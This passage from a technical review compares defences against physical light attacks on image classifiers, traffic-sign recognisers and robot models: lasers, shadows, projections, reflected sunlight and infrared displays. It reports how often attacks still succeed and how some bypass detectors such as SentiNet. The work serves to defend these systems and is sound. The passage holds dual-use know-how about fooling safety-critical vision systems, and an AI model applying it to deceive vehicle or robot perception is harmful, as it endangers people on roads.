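Retraining lowered the attacks' success rates by between a sixth and two fifths, and clean accuracy barely fell in the papers that report it. Retraining is therefore worth doing, but all four attacks still succeeded on most pictures.

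The extra queries add little time to the attack. Sun and colleagues timed the original laser search at 7 to 19 seconds, so three times as many queries would take about a minute at most on similar equipment. The increase is a greater obstacle if the attacker has to send every query to a system that limits or records requests.

These searches used the retrained classifiers' own scores, so they adapted to the new weights. More restarts or more complicated shadows might have raised the success rates. All three groups tested their retrained classifiers only against simulated light, not against a real laser, shadow or lamp.

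### Accuracy under random light can mislead

Hu and colleagues' retrained network labelled more than 80% of pictures correctly for every neon colour, and more than 90% for most colours. A new search still fooled it 70.7% of the time. Both results can be true because the search makes hundreds of attempts per picture, while the accuracy test makes only one.

Suppose each random arrangement has a 0.35% chance of fooling the classifier. The classifier would then be 99.65% accurate under random light, but with 354 independent tries per picture, an attacker would succeed on

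$$1 - (1 - 0.0035)^{354} \approx 71\%$$

of them. In practice some pictures resist almost any light and others fail easily, so this is only an illustration. The real search also has an advantage over independent guesses, because it keeps the best spot it has found and adds to it.

The training pictures may also have been too uniform, because each one appears to contain spots of a single colour, whereas the search can mix colours. Hu and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they kept the test pictures separate from the training pictures, so those accuracy figures may be too high as well.

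### Cleaning the picture before classification

Another family of defences alters each picture before the classifier labels it. Wang and colleagues, who developed the reflected-sunlight attack RFLA, tested four such methods. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, pixel deflection swaps some pixels for their neighbours, and total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture with smoother colours. They also tested two networks that had been adversarially trained, though not with reflected light. Without any defence, RFLA fooled ordinary ImageNet networks on at least about 98% of pictures.

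| Defence | Triangle | Rectangle | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation minimisation | 84.4% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.5% | 80.3% | 45.1% | 81.6% |
| JPEG compression | 64.4% | 70.5% | 55.5% | 73.6% |
| Blur | 75.0% | 80.1% | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 57.3% | 67.8% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.1% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 62.9% |

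The attack's average success across the six defences was 64% to 77%, depending on the shape. (The paper's text gives 63% to 73%, which does not match its own table.)

Cleaning was designed to remove faint noise spread over many pixels. A patch of light is large and mostly uniform, so a blur five pixels wide changes little except its edges. Where cleaning did help, this may be because RFLA's search stops at the first wrong label, so almost any further change might restore the right one. A search that included the cleaning step could continue until the classifier also mislabelled the cleaned picture. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they ran the search this way.

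Total variation minimisation may itself have caused some errors. A patch attack in the same study fooled at most 66.1% of pictures on any of six undefended networks, but 76.5% after this treatment. There are no figures for clean pictures given the same treatment, which would show how many errors it causes alone.

### Ten defences compared on traffic signs

The broadest recent comparison is by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested ten defences on four networks, using simulated shadows and Hsiao and colleagues' simulated natural light. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the defences on two of the networks:

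| Defence | ResNet-18 on GTSRB: clean | Shadow | Natural light | ViT-B/16 on LISA: clean | Shadow | Natural light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy without a defence* | *96.0%* | *61.4%* | *75.8%* | *98.9%* | *60.2%* | *43.3%* |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −11.8 | −4.6 | +0.9 | +7.2 | +1.7 |
| Median filter | −4.8 | −12.8 | −7.5 | −1.1 | +1.8 | −3.4 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +8.0 | +3.7 |
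| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −29.4 | −8.3 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| Training with blur and noise | −3.2 | −12.6 | −7.1 | −0.2 | −23.2 | −21.6 |
| Averaging over noisy copies | −3.7 | −11.7 | −6.8 | −1.1 | +9.7 | +0.1 |
| Language-guided training | +4.0 | +12.5 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +1.5 |

Most of the conventional defences lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under both kinds of light. JPEG compression lowered its accuracy on shaded signs by nearly 12 points but raised the other network's by 7, so results on one classifier are a poor guide to results on another.

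Language-guided training is the group's own method, and the only one that improved accuracy on every combination of network, dataset and attack. A vision-language model describes each class of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign". A text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and an extra training loss pulls the features of each picture towards the description of the correct sign. A second loss uses the similarity between class names, so that "speed limit 50" counts as closer to "speed limit 60" than to "no entry". The trained classifier doesn't use the text, so it runs as fast as before. Training with the descriptions raised accuracy on shaded signs by 12.5 points, while training with irrelevant text lowered it by 6.4, which suggests that the meaning of the descriptions matters.

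The biggest gain under natural light was 13.2 points, for ResNet-34 on LISA, but that raised accuracy only from 42.3% to 55.5%. Small differences in the table may not be reliable, because one entry for the method with fewer colour levels implies a clean accuracy of more than 100%.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tuned all the attack pictures on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and never ran the attack searches on the defended networks. They leave attacks that have direct access to the network for future work. Their one physical test used printed strips on a speed limit sign. The number of correct labels rose from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16, but the test did not measure performance under real light.

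### Guarantees that are too small for light

Certified defences promise that no change below a stated size can alter the label. The best known is randomised smoothing, which labels many copies of a picture with different random noise and returns the most common answer. If $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, $p_B$ the share for the runner-up and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the label is safe against any change of total size less than

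$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

Even with strong noise ($\sigma = 0.5$ for pixel values from 0 to 1) and a near-unanimous vote of 99% to 1%, $R$ is only 1.16. A shadow that darkens a quarter of a 32 × 32 colour picture by 0.3 has a size of about 8.3, about seven times $R$. The guarantee covers all pixel changes of size less than $R$, including many that a shadow can't produce. A guarantee limited to triangular shadows would need to cover only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners and the shadow's depth, but none of the laser, shadow, reflected-light or neon studies provides one.

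The noise also lowers the accuracy of classifiers that were not trained with it. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' comparison, averaging over noisy copies cut one network's accuracy on clean LISA signs from 99.3% to 27.6%.

### Projected light and SentiNet

Lovisotto and colleagues tested defences against SLAP on video of real projected light. One was SentiNet, which detects physical attacks by looking for small regions with unusual influence on the label. It cuts out the most influential region and pastes it onto other, harmless pictures. If most of them then get the same label, SentiNet treats the region as an attack. For example, it would flag a sticker on a picture of a cat if pasting the sticker onto other pictures made the classifier label them all "toaster".

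SLAP bypassed SentiNet in more than 95% of frames on average, with a range of 93% to 100% depending on the classifier and the light level. The projection covers the whole sign, so SentiNet cuts out something close to the sign itself. An ordinary stop sign pasted onto another picture would also tend to change the label, so it is hard to tell an attacked sign from an ordinary one. A few small laser spots might be easier to detect, but Lovisotto and colleagues tested only their own projections.

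They also tried random resizing and padding, and adversarial training. For the latter, they trained new classifiers with an added loss for errors on pictures that one gradient step had altered. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier missed the stop sign:

| Classifier and ambient light | No defence | Random resizing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN, 120 lux | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% |
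| GTSRB-CNN, 300 lux | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% |
| GTSRB-CNN, 600 lux | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% |
| LISA-CNN, 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 0.06% |
| LISA-CNN, 300 lux | 99.81% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| LISA-CNN, 600 lux | 69.05% | 95.71% | 0.04% |

Random resizing did more harm than good, because expectation over transformation had already optimised the projections for changes in size, while the classifiers performed poorly on resized images.

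Adversarial training looks far better, and it only slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB-CNN and from 95.9% to 95.55% for LISA-CNN. But the researchers tested the retrained classifiers on the old videos instead of computing new projections for them. The old projections may have failed partly because they were tuned to the classifiers' previous weights, so an attacker who tuned new ones might do better.

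### Making shadows matter less

A shadow lowers the lightness of neighbouring pixels by about the same factor, which gives a defender something to exploit. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang and colleagues add two black-and-white maps to the classifier's input. One marks edges. The other, an adaptive threshold, marks whether each pixel is lighter than the average of its surroundings. If $x$ is a pixel's lightness and $\bar{x}$ the local average, then

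$$kx > k\bar{x} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x > \bar{x}$$

so the map stays the same well inside a shadow, however dark the shadow is. It still changes along the shadow's edge, where the surroundings include both lit and shaded pixels, and the edge map may pick up the shadow's outline as well. Wang and colleagues ran the shadow search again on their defended networks and report better robustness than Zhong and colleagues' retraining gave. The approach suits shadows in particular, because a coloured spot can change one colour reading without changing the others.

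Software could also remove the shadow before classification. But shadow removal now usually relies on neural networks, which can also be attacked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) tests removal networks against noise designed for them. *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that such attacks put stronger noise in the lit parts and weaker noise in the shadow, where people would notice it more. These attacks edit the image file, so they don't show that an attacker could defeat shadow removal with light alone.

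### Does training on one kind of light protect against another?

None of the laser, shadow and neon groups tested its retrained classifier against another group's attack. Retraining against one attack would probably protect only partially against the others. For example, training with shadows teaches a network to tolerate darker patches, but a laser adds a bright coloured stripe.

Some indirect evidence suggests that general training helps. Hu and colleagues also attacked a ResNet50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly distorted versions of each picture. The neon attack succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the ordinary ResNet50. Against two other improved versions of ResNet50, it succeeded 77.2% and 76.4% of the time. None of these networks had trained on neon light, but the best of them reduced the attack's success rate by more than half as much as neon training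 did. In the robot experiments of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, training on general changes of colour, brightness and sharpness restored most of the performance lost to coloured spotlights.

Lu and colleagues trained robot models on a mixture of six camera attacks, three of which used light. Attacked pictures made up 30% of the data, with a random type and strength each time. These are the average shares of simulated tasks that OpenVLA, the most vulnerable model, completed under attacks of medium strength:

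| Light | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Blinding laser | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Laser stripes | 24.4% | 68.2% |

Retraining nearly removed the effect of the blinding laser and greatly reduced that of the stripes, but it hardly helped against projected images, even though the training mixture included them. Every attack in the test had also appeared in training, so the results do not show that retraining protects against new kinds of light. Lu and colleagues tested the original models on a real robot arm, but not the retrained ones.

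### Detecting the light itself

A defence can also raise an alarm without identifying the sign. Kühr and colleagues built a detector for their spinning infrared display. It looks for areas where all three colour readings are near their maximum, then checks the surrounding pixels. On their camera, infrared light leaves a magenta fringe, so more of these pixels have very high red and blue readings than very high green ones.

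The defence was tested on more than 180,000 real photographs. It detected 98.9% of frames showing a display in front of a stop sign at night and 79.3% by day, but only 55.5% of those showing a 20-centimetre display in front of a speed limit sign. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless pictures. Those pictures came from the same test scenes, however, and the brake lights, shop signs and reflections on a busy road could produce more false alarms.

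The rule depends on how one sensor records infrared, so each camera model would need its own version. It also requires a fully overexposed area, which a dimmer display might not produce. Kühr and colleagues did not test an attacker who adjusts the display to avoid detection. An infrared cut-off filter is a more dependable defence against this attack.

### Checking whether models and sensors agree

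Comparing the outputs of two models can reveal an attack that fools only one of them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested this defence in a car, using an object detector and a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. The car drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector was wrong but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the mismatch exposed the attack. However, the test used a printed pattern instead of light, and the pattern targeted only the detector.

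The neon results suggest that comparing the labels given by different networks could catch some light attacks. Photographs taken at 30 degrees always fooled ResNet50 but fooled VGG19 only 27.9% of the time. The results for real reflected sunlight are less encouraging, because it fooled all three networks equally often in RFLA's tests. The networks might still have given different wrong labels, which a comparison could detect.

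An attacker who expects the system to compare several classifiers can tune the light against all of them together. Li and colleagues developed their projector attack partly because systems increasingly combine classifiers. Agreement checks also produce false alarms. If two classifiers each misread 1% of ordinary signs independently, they will disagree on about one sign in 50, and the car needs a safe response each time.

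It is harder to fool several different sensors with the same light. Wang and colleagues suggest combining sensors to defend against RFLA, but they did not test this. LiDAR can confirm that an octagonal plate stands beside the road, which would help if a projection hid a stop sign from the camera. An up-to-date map can help with speed limits, but not with temporary ones at roadworks.

Adding a second sensor does not make attacks impossible either. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that spoofs a camera and a LiDAR so that both appear to support the same false object. This takes considerably more work than aiming a lamp at a sign, because the attacker has to deceive both sensors at the same time and place.
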